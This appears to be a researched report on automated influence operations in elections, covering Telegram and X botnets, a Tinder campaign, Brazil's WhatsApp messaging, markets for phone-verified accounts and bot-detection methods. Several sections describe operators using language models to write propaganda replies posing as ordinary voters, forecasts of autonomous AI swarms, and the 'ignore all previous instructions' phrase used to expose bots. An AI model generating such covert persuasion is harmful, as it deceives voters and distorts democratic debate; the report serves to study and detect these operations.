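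A network of 3,634 automated accounts posted comments in channels for people living in Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025), written with the company OpenMinds, covers their activity from January 2024 to April 2025. The comments praised Russia, disparaged the Ukrainian government and raised doubts about what Ukraine would do if it regained the territory. The Atlantic Council's *Digital occupation* (2025), the page that launched the research, puts the total at more than 316,000 comments in these channels. The average was about 87 per account over the 16 months, but the comments were very unevenly distributed.

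One account was active for a single day, 11 May 2024. UNITED24 Media's *Kremlin Deploys AI Bots to Flood Telegram with Propaganda* reports that it posted nearly 1,400 comments in 65 channels and chats between the morning and midnight, Moscow time, or one every 36 seconds on average. Posting at that rate would have taken about 14 hours without a break, which is good evidence of automation. Only about 30 of the comments appeared in local forums followed by residents of occupied areas. The network as a whole also posted mostly elsewhere. Euromaidan Press' *Digital occupation* mentions another three million messages in broader Ukrainian and Russian groups, so fewer than one in ten of the network's comments were in the channels the research is named after.

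Some of these comments were probably AI-generated and fitted to each conversation, as news reports described them. But dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, reports that only about a third of the comments in the occupied-territory channels were unique, so the operators evidently reused a lot of text, whether or not AI wrote it.

According to dev.ua, 95 per cent of the bots' comments were unique by the time of Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025. The software monitored new posts and tailored its propaganda to them. Under one post about rain in a Moldovan city, more than a dozen comments blamed President Maia Sandu for ruining the country's weather. The bots also posted less at night, as people do. Investigators looking for repeated sentences or round-the-clock activity would have found this network much harder to spot than the one in occupied Ukraine.

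Telegram is fairly open to researchers but gives them little help in checking their conclusions. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They could record each message's text and time, its numbers of views, forwards, replies and reactions, and the source of anything forwarded. But Telegram publishes no data on networks it has removed, so they had no confirmed campaigns on which to test detection methods and planted AI-written ones instead.

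Methods that look for identical text, shared links or synchronised posting failed once the planted campaigns reworded their messages, staggered them or dropped the links. Comparing the meaning of messages across languages found the loud campaigns but not the quiet ones. It also wrongly flagged some political perspectives more often than others, which is a serious problem in election investigations. Speed was also a weak clue, because one forward in ten in the data as collected came within about two minutes of the original.

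Telegram's view counter is only a rough guide to who saw the Ukrainian comments. It counts views of the channel's post, and many readers would never have opened the comments. On the other hand, residents had fewer places to look for a different opinion. Euromaidan Press reports that the occupiers had forced them onto Russian phone and internet providers, cut off Ukrainian media and launched dozens of channels posing as local news outlets. It is very hard to find out whether the comments changed anyone's mind, because people living under occupation have good reason not to answer a pollster honestly.

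OpenMinds works with governments, including Ukraine's (AFP, carried by BSS, 2025), so it has an interest in exposing Russian operations. The posting rates are still strong evidence that software ran the accounts. Similar fake users appear on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. The Moscow Times' *Online Russia Invents Ukrainians Who Cheer On Its Occupation* (2025) found invented Ukrainians commenting and arguing with one another on pages run by the occupation authorities. One of them, "Roman", had a profile picture taken from a sports-nutrition channel on Telegram.

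### Tinder: real profiles on loan

During Britain's 2017 general election, activists led by Yara Rodrigues Fowler and Charlotte Goodman asked supporters to lend them their Tinder profiles. On Tinder, a dating app, two people can exchange messages only after each has approved the other's profile. A program used the borrowed profiles to approve large numbers of people in closely fought constituencies, then started conversations with its matches about voting, in support of Labour. The organisers said it sent between 30,000 and 40,000 messages, mainly to people aged 18 to 25.

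Every profile belonged to a real person who had agreed to take part, but software was writing the messages. Recipients thought they were talking to the profile's owner. A check that looked only for stolen photographs or invented biographies would have found nothing wrong.

*On the Robustness of Democratic Electoral Processes to Computational Propaganda* (Givi, Delabays and colleagues, 2024) attributes the bots to the Labour Party and notes that some people have credited such efforts with its narrow wins in several constituencies. However, independent activists ran the program, and the evidence for its effect is thin. A few messages could have made the difference in Dudley North, a target seat that Labour held by 22 votes, but testing that would require knowing how many recipients were registered there, how many of them voted, and how many would have voted anyway. The chats were private, and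 the organisers' total includes any messages that recipients ignored.

### WhatsApp: Brazil's 2018 election

Companies market messaging apps as places for private conversation, but parties and campaigns also use them heavily, as Olaizola Rosenblat, Trauthig and Woolley (2024) describe in *Covert Campaigns*. Bradshaw and Howard's 2018 inventory found disinformation campaigns on chat apps in about a fifth of the 48 countries it listed. Most were in the Global South, where large public groups are common.

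WhatsApp has no public feed or ranking for bots to manipulate, so senders message a list of phone numbers directly, or post in groups and hope that members forward the message. In 2018 a group could have up to 256 members, and users in Brazil could forward a message to 20 chats at once. One person's forward could reach up to 5,100 others (20 groups of 255), and any of them could forward it again. WhatsApp cut the forwarding limit to five chats in January 2019.

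On 18 October 2018, ten days before Brazil's presidential runoff, the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* reported that businesses supporting Jair Bolsonaro were paying marketing firms to send bulk messages against his opponent's party. If true, this would have been illegal, because Brazil bans companies from donating to campaigns. Bolsonaro denied involvement. The following year, a WhatsApp executive acknowledged that companies had used automated systems to send bulk messages during the election, in breach of the app's rules.

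The American think tank CEPR (2020) later treated the whole allegation as fact, writing that businessmen had illegally spent more than $3 million on an operation that sent hundreds of millions of messages and aided Bolsonaro's victory. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court was more cautious. In October 2021 it unanimously rejected two cases seeking to remove Bolsonaro and his vice-president from office. Most of the judges accepted that bulk messaging had taken place, but they lacked adequate proof of the messages' content, reach or effect on the election, so they could not find the abuse serious enough to annul the result. The court also ruled that candidates could lose office in future for using messaging apps to spread mass disinformation.

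The ruling neither cleared the campaign of using bulk messages nor established that the messages had swung the vote. Bolsonaro won the runoff by nearly 11 million votes. Even 300 million messages would have been only about two per registered voter, and the judges could not reliably tell how many recipients had read them.

Facebook could supply much better evidence about its own platforms because it could inspect both the posts and the accounts behind them. Its *July 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) announced that it had removed 33 Facebook accounts, 14 Pages, a group and 37 Instagram accounts, and linked them to people including employees of the offices of Bolsonaro and two of his sons. WhatsApp, which has the same owner, can detect an account that sends messages at an inhuman rate, but it cannot read the messages because they are encrypted.

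### Why reach in private groups is hard to measure

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipients' devices can read a message. Messages have no public view count, and nobody outside the company can list all the groups in a country. Researchers have found two partial ways around these limits.

One way to study messaging apps is to join groups that publish an invitation link. Researchers at the Federal University of Minas Gerais joined several hundred Brazilian political groups this way during the 2018 campaign. They could then record what people posted and when, and find the same image or phone number in several groups. Such matches can be good evidence of coordination, especially if one number posts in dozens of groups within seconds.

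Groups that recruit strangers through public links attract people who are unusually interested in politics, and a sample of these groups leaves out the family and church groups where many people get their news. Joining a group gives a researcher its membership list, but not a record of how many members read each message. If a bulk sender wrote to people individually, the researcher would see the message only if a recipient forwarded it to one of the monitored groups.

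The alternative is data donation, in which volunteers share copies of their own chats. These can include private groups, and researchers can use a survey to connect what people received with what they believed. The other people in the chats haven't agreed to take part, so researchers have to remove personal details and often study only messages that spread widely. People with embarrassing chats may also refuse to donate.

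Sample size is another problem. Suppose that 500 people in a country of 100 million voters donate their chats, and five of them received a particular false message. That is 1 per cent of the sample, which would correspond to a million voters. Even if the donors were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 330,000 to 2.3 million voters. If none of the 500 had received the message, the true number could still be as high as about 600,000, which is in principle more than enough to matter in a close vote. Real donors are volunteers, so the true uncertainty is larger.

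Neither method normally reveals who paid for a message. By the time it reaches a family group, the sender may be a relative who believes it.

### The market for phone-verified accounts

Whatever the platform, operators who need many new accounts usually have to enter a code that the platform sends by text message to a phone number. Vendors sell access to these codes, which they receive on "farms" of thousands of SIM cards and virtual numbers. The customer gets a verified account without owning a phone in the country concerned.

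This market has grown a great deal. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that websites offering disposable phone numbers were receiving millions of messages a year connected with creating fake accounts, compared with thousands in the last available measurement, from 2018. Some of the sites' operators appeared to have close ties to sellers of ready-made accounts. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) reports that websites reselling accounts have continued to multiply since December 2024.

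*Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science* in December 2025 by Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at Cambridge, presents a price index for these codes and covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The team identified 17 vendors and, from the ten with the most web traffic, chose those that sold codes of comparable quality and whose prices and stock they could collect automatically. The index uses four vendors at any one time. A program records each vendor's price and number of available verifications for every combination of country and platform.

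The index then averages the prices, giving more weight to vendors with more stock. If one vendor has 90,000 verifications at 10 cents and another has 10,000 at $1, the average is 19 cents. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

| Verification | Average price |
|---|---|
| Japan, all platforms | $4.93 |
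| Australia, all platforms | $3.24 |
| United States, all platforms | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom, all platforms | $0.10 |
| Russia, all platforms | $0.08 |
| WhatsApp, all countries | $1.02 |
| Telegram, all countries | $0.89 |
| TikTok, all countries | $0.11 |
| X and Instagram, all countries | $0.10 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. Prices can vary just as much between platforms within one country. The Jerusalem Post reported that a US number for WhatsApp cost about $3 and one for X cost 8 cents.

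A working account can cost more than the listed price because verification sometimes fails. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large provider and more than 90 per cent with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number, since platforms now block many virtual ones. If a vendor charged for failed attempts, each successful verification at the 21 per cent rate would cost, on average, nearly five times the listed price.

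Reusing a SIM card lowers the cost per account. *Identity Amortization* (2026) gives an example using older prices for Google accounts, when a single code cost 14 cents and a SIM card between 14 and 42 cents. The study assumes that each card can verify five accounts, because more than half of the abusive accounts in the original data belonged to groups of at least five that shared a number. The card would then cost between 3 and 8 cents per account, well below the price of a code. The old prices don't show what an account costs now, but multiplying the number of accounts in a botnet by the price of a code may still give a budget estimate that is far too high.

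### What happens to prices before elections

The Cambridge team compared verification prices on eight major platforms during the 30 days before 61 national elections between summer 2024 and summer 2025. On average, prices in the country holding the election rose by 12 per cent for Telegram and 15 per cent for WhatsApp. The team found no link between prices and elections for Facebook or Instagram.

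Their explanation is that WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers. A stranger with a foreign number looks suspicious to voters, so operators have to buy local numbers, which raises the local price. On Facebook, as Roozenbeek put it, an account registered in Russia can post about American elections "and most users will be none the wiser". In November 2026, the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala accused Pakistani accounts of posing as supporters of rival Indian parties to stir up conflict before the state election in Uttar Pradesh. Outsiders can seldom confirm such a claim from the posts alone, because many platforms don't display where an account was registered.

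The Cambridge explanation is plausible and fits the contrast between the platforms, but the price rises are not proof that political operators were the buyers. Scammers may also be busier around elections, and campaigns may want numbers for open bulk messaging. SMSPVA, one of the vendors in the index, told reporters that its customers were testers, marketers and people protecting their privacy. Much of the stock has no obvious connection with politics, including large numbers of verifications for Uber, Amazon and the gaming platform Steam.

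Prices can also rise because supply falls. If WhatsApp blocked more suspicious numbers before a vote, the remaining ones would become more expensive even if demand stayed the same. A legal change can also reduce supply. After Russia banned third-party account registration, vendors suspended sales of Russian numbers as of September 2025. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many verifications people bought. Sales should rise if demand pushed prices up and fall if a shortage did. The index records stock, which can fall for either reason.

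The index can also change when prices don't, because it weights each vendor's price by its stock. In the example above, if the cheap vendor's stock fell from 90,000 to 10,000, the average would jump from 19 to 55 cents. The stock could have fallen because somebody bought 80,000 verifications or because a platform blocked them.

A thousand WhatsApp verifications at the global average would cost $1,020, so a 15 per cent rise would add $153, which is unlikely to deter a campaign with any budget. The average over 61 elections also does not show which of them, if any, attracted a large operation, what the new accounts posted or whether voters saw it. In 2019 NATO StratCom COE paid €300 for more than 50,000 fake comments, likes, views and follows on four platforms, and found four-fifths of them still online four weeks later. This shows that purchased activity can survive for some time, but not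 that it reaches an audience.

Some operations barely use this market. Dek notes that governments often rely on their own closed infrastructure, though he suspects they outsource part of the work to smaller vendors. The volunteers' Tinder profiles already existed, and most of the Azerbaijani Pages needed only somebody's ordinary Facebook account, so neither operation would have had much effect on the price of a code.

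## How the accounts pass for people

Supporters lent their real profiles to Britain's Tinder campaign in 2017. Most operators have to invent profiles, because a new account has no photo, friends or history. Whatever they add makes the account more convincing but can also leave a trace.

Many of the examples in this section come from two networks. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes fox8, a botnet of 1,140 Twitter accounts that mainly promoted cryptocurrency. The same disguises would work in an election, though fox8 wasn't a political network. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes at least 686 accounts on X that replied to posts about American politics.

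### Faces, biographies and age

Many fox8 accounts posted selfies that the operator had copied from Instagram and other websites. A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture, can often find the real owner of a stolen photo. It won't help with a software-generated face, because no earlier copy exists. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) describes a network of accounts that used seemingly AI-generated portraits and attacked Qatar in replies to politicians. These accounts were easier to recognise from their shared text and close creation dates than from their portraits.

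The accounts that Linvill and Warren studied often used pictures of cartoon characters, Donald Trump, soldiers or Christian symbols, as many real people do. Every account had a European-sounding first name and surname, but only a minority had a biography, some as short as "Girl Mom :)" or "Christ is King!".

A reader can't check a biography like that, so it is more useful to look for a conflict between the account's claims and something the operator can't easily control. Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026) point out in *Ignore All Previous Instructions* that when X began showing users' locations, some popular accounts with names such as "TRUMP_ARMY_" turned out to be outside the United States. A foreign location doesn't prove that an account is a bot, since Trump has real supporters abroad, but it casts doubt on an account that claims to belong to a voter in Ohio.

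The date an account joined is easy to check. Fortune (2023) reported that a researcher noticed a network attacking Trump's Republican rivals because many of its accounts were created on the same day. Operators can avoid this by using old accounts. Most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old, although Yang and Menczer did not establish whether the operator had bought them, hijacked them or kept them in reserve. The accounts averaged about 150 tweets each, or fewer than two a month over seven years. A long silence followed by a burst of posts on one subject is a reason to look more closely, but real people also return to neglected accounts when an election interests them.

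### Habits and friends

Posting all night used to be one of the clearest signs of automation, but the Telegram bots in Moldova's 2025 election slowed down at night. Posting hours are nearly useless for judging a single account, because a bot can pause overnight and a person who posts all night may work night shifts. Hundreds of accounts are harder to disguise, because they may all stop posting at the same moment or keep the hours of a time zone other than the one they claim to live in.

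Small talk makes an account look less like a campaign tool. Much of the Clemson network's output consisted of replies about football, hockey, basketball and baseball, which Linvill and Warren interpret as camouflage. Chinese operators had a similar plan for Facebook. One of the internal work reports they edited with ChatGPT stressed "daily life personas" and lifestyle content, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). A person's small talk usually has some continuity, such as the same team, job or friends, which is missing when an account cheers for whichever team the last post mentioned.

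Copying real people's words is an easy way for a bot to sound human. Searching for a distinctive sentence in quotation marks may find the original, or other accounts using it. People also copy and paste, as they did with the false story about the Leeds hospital, so a match is stronger evidence of a fake account when the text claims to describe a personal experience.

Bot accounts can gain followers by following one another. Accounts in the fox8 botnet had an average of 74 followers, about 14 of them from within the botnet. The number from within the botnet varied little between accounts, whereas in ordinary networks a few people have many followers and most have few. Fox8 accounts also replied to one another unusually often. Yang and Menczer found replies between 0.2 per cent of all possible pairs, compared with 0.016 per cent in a group of other accounts that had mentioned AI. A reader can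 check whether several accounts share followers, but members of a local party branch would probably share followers too.

A human operator can also take over when somebody replies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the best-documented example, a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men. A chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, where human workers and automated messages continued the conversation. Political operators could do the same, but there is little good evidence that they do, and the Clemson accounts never answered anyone who replied to them. Likely signs of a handover would be a sudden change in fluency or speed, or a failure to remember earlier messages.

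### What language models changed

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, let operators produce new text for every account and reply. The operator of Fox8, an early botnet of this kind, was careless, and its accounts sometimes tweeted ChatGPT's refusals to follow an instruction.

Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts between October 2022 and April 2023. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and concluded that 76 probably belonged to people posting or sharing ChatGPT's answers, so the phrase alone was poor evidence of a bot.

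The search began with the leaked refusals. Some of the suspicious accounts kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets. The researchers defined the network as every account that linked to any of these sites, 1,140 in total. The three sites shared an IP address, seemed to share a design, and were registered at most a day apart.

The accounts' recent tweets included 1,205 leaks, about one per account on average. Four-fifths were refusals to write something harmful or hateful. A harmless request would rarely have produced a refusal, so this share doesn't show that most of the operator's instructions were hateful.

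Without the leaks, the accounts would have been difficult to recognise individually. They wrote original tweets, replied, reposted and sometimes chatted with each other, and Botometer, a widely used detection program, rated nearly all of them as human. They were easier to recognise as a group, because most had a similar mix of original tweets, replies and reposts, while real people's habits varied much more.

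The Clemson network used the same technique in politics. Its accounts wrote more than 130,000 posts between 23 January and September 2024, though Linvill and Warren's summary gives March as the start. Every post was a reply, which the software fitted to the subject of the original post while supporting Trump or attacking Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and other Democrats. The replies were mostly opinions and rarely outright falsehoods, so fact-checkers would have had little to correct.

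Text posted by mistake again revealed how the network worked. One reply in May 2024 identified its writer as an OpenAI model. In June the operator switched to Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions, and the posts often included the model's signature or notes about its instructions. According to one note, the tweet didn't mention Israel, "as specified in the instructions". A note like this is better evidence of automation than the phrase that led to the discovery of fox8, because a person would have little reason to add it to a comment.

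By mid-September the network's 130,000 posts had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one reaction for every 23 posts. A typical post still got several dozen views, which could amount to several million views in total, though not from several million different people. The accounts averaged 24 followers, most of them apparently fake, so most of the views must have come from the threads where the accounts replied. The network also took sides in two Republican primaries, backing Frank LaRose for the Senate in Ohio and Blake Masters for the House in Arizona, who both lost.

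Linvill and Warren thought the network was too large and too carefully designed to be one enthusiast's hobby, and considered a domestic campaign likely. But a network's size is becoming weaker evidence that more than one person runs it. DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) quotes a researcher who examined another AI-run network and thought it could "easily be the work of just one person". Its posts had so many uncorrected mistakes that she doubted anyone was reading them before they went out.

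In 2016, an operation's output gave some idea of how many people it employed. The Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people and published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The Clemson network posted more than 1,000 replies a day on several days. The comparison is rough because a short reply takes less work than a blog post, and because two or three items per employee per week seems too few to be the agency's whole output.

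### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best evidence of what AI does for propagandists in practice comes from DC Weekly, a website rather than a bot network. The site posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. It mixed ordinary news with invented stories, such as one about Ukraine's president buying yachts. This mix helped with narrative laundering, in which a false story passes through intermediaries until real people repeat it.

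Until September 2023 the site copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Around 20 September it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media with a chosen slant. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site's output before and after the change, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

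Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. The range of topics also widened, with a measure of how many topics the average article touched on rising from 0.29 to 0.45. Leaked notes suggest that the operators also used AI to score articles and help choose which to rewrite.

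To test persuasiveness, Wack and colleagues showed American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after it. They analysed answers from 880 people, who rated how far they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Reading articles from either period increased agreement. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and credibility ratings did not differ significantly.

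The operators therefore published much more without a detectable loss of quality. AI did not make the articles more persuasive, but the older ones were a demanding comparison because professional partisan writers had written them. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators made other changes at the same time, such as adding staff. They also paid survey participants to read articles that most voters would never have come across.

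### AI in use by 2026, and the forecast of swarms

Developers of AI models can see evidence that outside researchers can't, such as operators' requests and the internal documents they paste in. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who edited status reports on "cyber special operations". The status reports indicated that the operations involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms. The user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. Later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT's help.

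The same publication covers ChatGPT accounts with links to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network. They produced batches of short comments. Accounts that appeared to be in different parts of the world then posted the comments on X and Telegram. Some of the operation's AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the account mattered more than the use of AI.

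In June 2026 OpenAI reported on Chinese operators who used "daily life personas" and probably worked for a private company with provincial government clients. They posed as ordinary Americans complaining that data centres had raised their electricity bills, and as Chinese immigrants, students and mothers in the United States. They also asked for code to automate logins and manage accounts on several platforms. Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no engagement.

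That August, X disclosed similar material. According to the OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), the 200 accounts attacking data centres used ChatGPT and AI-generated cartoons. The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that Darren Linvill of Clemson identified at least 59 of the accounts but only 90 posts. That is about three posts for every two accounts, which is hardly enough to establish a personality.

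Some operators now hide behind real people. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that a Russian operation in Latin America set up a "Social Research Center" under a fabricated identity and recruited local researchers, who apparently worked in good faith. Checking the researchers' profiles would have revealed nothing wrong, because the false identity belonged to the person who appeared to run the centre.

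OpenAI benefits from showing that it catches abusers, and it sees only the operators who use its products. Even so, its reports consistently describe people who use AI for parts of their work but choose the targets and run the campaign themselves.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect much more of this work to become automatic. *Science* published the paper in January 2026. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties, some of which already exist in simpler forms:

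| Property of a swarm | What investigators have observed | What is still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identities and memory | Accounts with a fixed name, picture and political slant | Personas that remember people and build relationships over months |
| Shared goals, varied content | Hundreds of accounts supporting one side in different words | Agents that divide the work among themselves |
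| Adaptation in real time | Replies fitted to each post; people who test topics and formats | Software that runs huge numbers of tests and changes tactics by itself |
| Little human oversight | Posts that nobody seems to have checked | Campaigns that software plans and directs |
| Use of several platforms | People who use AI-written code to manage accounts on several sites | Agents that move between sites without direction |

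The paper's warnings about democracy are also conditional. Swarms might make a fringe opinion look like common sense, or drive a politician offline with abuse that seems spontaneous. Schroeder and colleagues think one tactic, flooding the web with text for future AI models to learn from, may already be in use. They cite Russia's "Pravda" network, whose hundreds of sites duplicate articles and attract few human visitors. These traits are reasonable evidence that the sites are aimed at AI models, but they don't show how much the models absorbed.

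In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect operations that combine people and AI to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and credibility and software supplying volume, translation and variety.

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) had ten AI agents promote a candidate and a hashtag among 40 simulated ordinary users. Agents that knew only who their allies were coordinated almost as closely as agents that held regular discussions and voted on strategy. The simulated users were also language models, so the experiment is evidence about coordination but not about persuading voters.

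The lack of known swarms is only partly reassuring. Fox8 and the Clemson network came to light through their operators' mistakes, which a more careful operator could filter out with a simple keyword search. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent careless operators.

### Whether people can tell

Experiments suggest that people are poor at recognising bots. In earlier studies, usually fewer than half of the accounts that participants called bots were bots, according to the review in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026). More experience of social media did not reliably help and may have made people overconfident.

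La Gatta and colleagues then analysed a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network. The organisers recruited 225 Americans, of whom 86 took part, and added 80 bots in four campaigns. One campaign promoted a wealth tax and another the safety of genetically modified food. The bots used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which software repeats what earns a reward. They earned points for gaining followers and shifting opinion, and lost points when a detection program suspended them. Each day the participants listed the accounts they suspected of being bots, without learning whether they were right.

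They didn't improve over the five days, and nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots. Multiple reports were more reliable than single ones. Of the accounts with one report, 47 per cent were bots, compared with 86 per cent of those with four, though only seven accounts had four reports.

The study also tested AI detectors, and combinations of detectors with people's reports:

| Method | Share of accounts classified correctly |
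|---|---|
| Calling every account a bot | 51.3% |
| Best single AI detector, before training on this experiment | 55.8% |
| People's reports, all counted equally | 58.4% |
| People's reports, weighted by each person's reliability | 64.5% |
| Best combination of AI detectors, after training on this experiment | 77.7% |
| Best combination of people and AI | 79.5% |

People were better at spotting bots than every detector that hadn't been trained on data from the campaign. Their weighted reports also beat two of the four detectors that had been trained on part of it, but not the other two or any combination of detectors. Weighting the reports required knowing who had been right, which is rarely possible in a real election. Adding people to the trained detectors raised accuracy by less than two percentage points, or about three of the 166 accounts that were bots or active participants. The human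 scores are consistent with a test of those 166 accounts, although La Gatta and colleagues describe the test as covering all 305 accounts on the site.

Almost half of those 166 accounts were bots, which made accusations unusually likely to be right. The weighted reports correctly identified 51 per cent of the bots but wrongly labelled 23 per cent of the people as bots. If only one account in 20 were a bot, the same rates would make about nine in ten accusations false.

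The participants were also unusual. They came from a website for paid online tasks, 84 per cent of the recruits were men, and nearly all had degrees. The bots had learned to fool a program rather than people, mainly by varying when they posted, liked and followed. The experiment provides little evidence of how well someone would recognise a language model during a long conversation.

### Why "ignore all previous instructions" is weak evidence

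Some users test a suspected bot by telling it to ignore its previous instructions and do something silly. The best-known example is a screenshot in which an apparently pro-Russian account answers with a cupcake recipe. Day and colleagues recommend the tactic as a peaceful way for users to expose propaganda, but they label the screenshot unverified.

A recipe given in reply to another account's prompt is weak evidence of automation, because a person can post one as a joke. Someone can also fake a screenshot of the exchange or run both accounts. If the exchange is genuine and still online, it suggests that a language model wrote the reply, but it doesn't show who runs the account, whether the account belongs to a network or whether anyone else read the exchange. Some bots are also openly automated.

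A normal answer proves even less because, as Day and colleagues acknowledge, a bot that resists the order may then look authentic. The operator may have filtered the incoming message, or a person may have taken over. Day and colleagues see little harm in a mistaken test, but Schroeder and colleagues warn in *Science* that people can discredit real opponents by falsely calling them bots.

Silence is no more informative, since most people ignore odd messages from strangers. The Clemson accounts never answered replies, so this test would not have exposed any of them.

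## Deciding whether an account is automated, and counting bots

A referendum debate can involve hundreds of thousands of accounts, and people are poor at recognising even one bot, so researchers who want a total use a rule or a program to sort the accounts. Two methods produced most of the famous counts. The simpler one treats every account that posts above a certain rate as automated. The other uses software trained on examples of bots and humans. The team that built the most popular program of this kind wrote in *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) that nobody knew exactly how many bots there were and that estimates varied wildly. Estimates still vary wildly, largely because both methods make mistakes and researchers seldom know how many.

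### Activity rules

The best-known rule for identifying automated accounts by how often they post comes from a study of the Brexit referendum of 23 June 2016. For *Bots, #StrongerIn, and #Brexit*, Howard and Kollanyi (2016) collected more than 1.5 million tweets about the vote, from 313,832 accounts, between 5 and 12 June. They classed an account as using "heavy automation" if it posted at least 50 times a day, which they took to mean 350 tweets over the collection period. These accounts posted 14 per cent of the tweets that the researchers sorted by hashtag.

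A rule like this takes little effort to apply, and anyone with the data can check it, but high activity can reflect enthusiasm as well as automation. Howard and Kollanyi acknowledged that a very active person might reach 50 posts a day, especially by reposting, and that some bots tweet only occasionally.

The figure most people remember from the same paper is that less than 1 per cent of the accounts produced almost a third of the messages. The abstract lists this among its findings about political bots. But the group was just under 2,000 accounts that had tweeted 100 or more times in the week. That minimum is about 14 tweets a day, less than a third of the researchers' threshold for heavy automation, and they wrote that not even a majority of these users were bots. The figure shows that a few accounts dominated the debate on Twitter, whether or not they were automated.

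The paper also gives little support to the idea that automation favoured Leave. Heavily automated accounts wrote 14.7 per cent of the tweets that used only Leave hashtags and 15.1 per cent of those that used only Remain hashtags. Leave had more automated tweets in total (97,431 against 28,075) because it had more tweets of every kind. The most active account on each side, @ivoteLeave and @ivotestay, was a bot that reposted its own side's messages. (The "Brexit botnet" that Bastos and Mercea described is a separate finding, based on accounts that disappeared from Twitter shortly after the vote.)

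Researchers have disputed rules of thumb that identify bots by their number of tweets, according to MediaWell, the Social Science Research Council's research review. Such rules have also become less reliable. The accounts in the Clemson network, which replied to posts about American politics in 2024, averaged less than one post a day. A threshold of 50 posts a day would miss a typical account in that network but flag a retired campaigner who reposted all day.

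### How Botometer scores an account

Researchers at Indiana University released the most widely used detection program, Botometer, in May 2014. It was then called BotOrNot. It works in four steps, and the researcher using it usually adds a fifth:

1. The program turns an account's public data into numbers, called features. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016), in *BotOrNot*, put their number at more than one thousand. They include the account's age, how often it tweets, how many followers its contacts have, and the grammar and mood of its posts.
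2. The developers assemble accounts that people have already labelled. In 2019 they had 57,155 "bots" and 30,853 "humans", according to Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*.
3. A learning method called a random forest uses these examples to build a large number of decision trees. Each tree asks a series of questions about the features and ends with a verdict.
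4. For a new account, the program combines the trees' verdicts and rescales the result to a score between 0 and 1 (the website showed it as 0 to 5).
5. The researcher picks a threshold and calls every account above it a bot.

Botometer's developers advised against using any fixed score as a dividing line, but many researchers needed to classify each account as a bot or not. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, found that researchers had chosen very different thresholds. The most common is 0.5, but the Pew Research Center used 0.43 in a 2018 study that concluded automated accounts had posted two-thirds of tweeted links to popular websites, and a team studying German politics used 0.76.

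The chance that an account is a bot depends on both its score and how common bots are in the debate, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance. Suppose that an account's combination of features is four times as common among bots as among humans. If half of all accounts are bots, this one has an 80 per cent chance of being a bot. The chance falls to 41 per cent if 15 per cent of accounts are bots, and to 17 per cent if 5 per cent are.

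Gallwitz and Kreil point out that Botometer's ordinary score assumes roughly half of accounts are bots. Later versions added a "complete automation probability", which assumes that 15 per cent are. That figure came from an earlier version of Botometer, whose results nobody had checked by hand.

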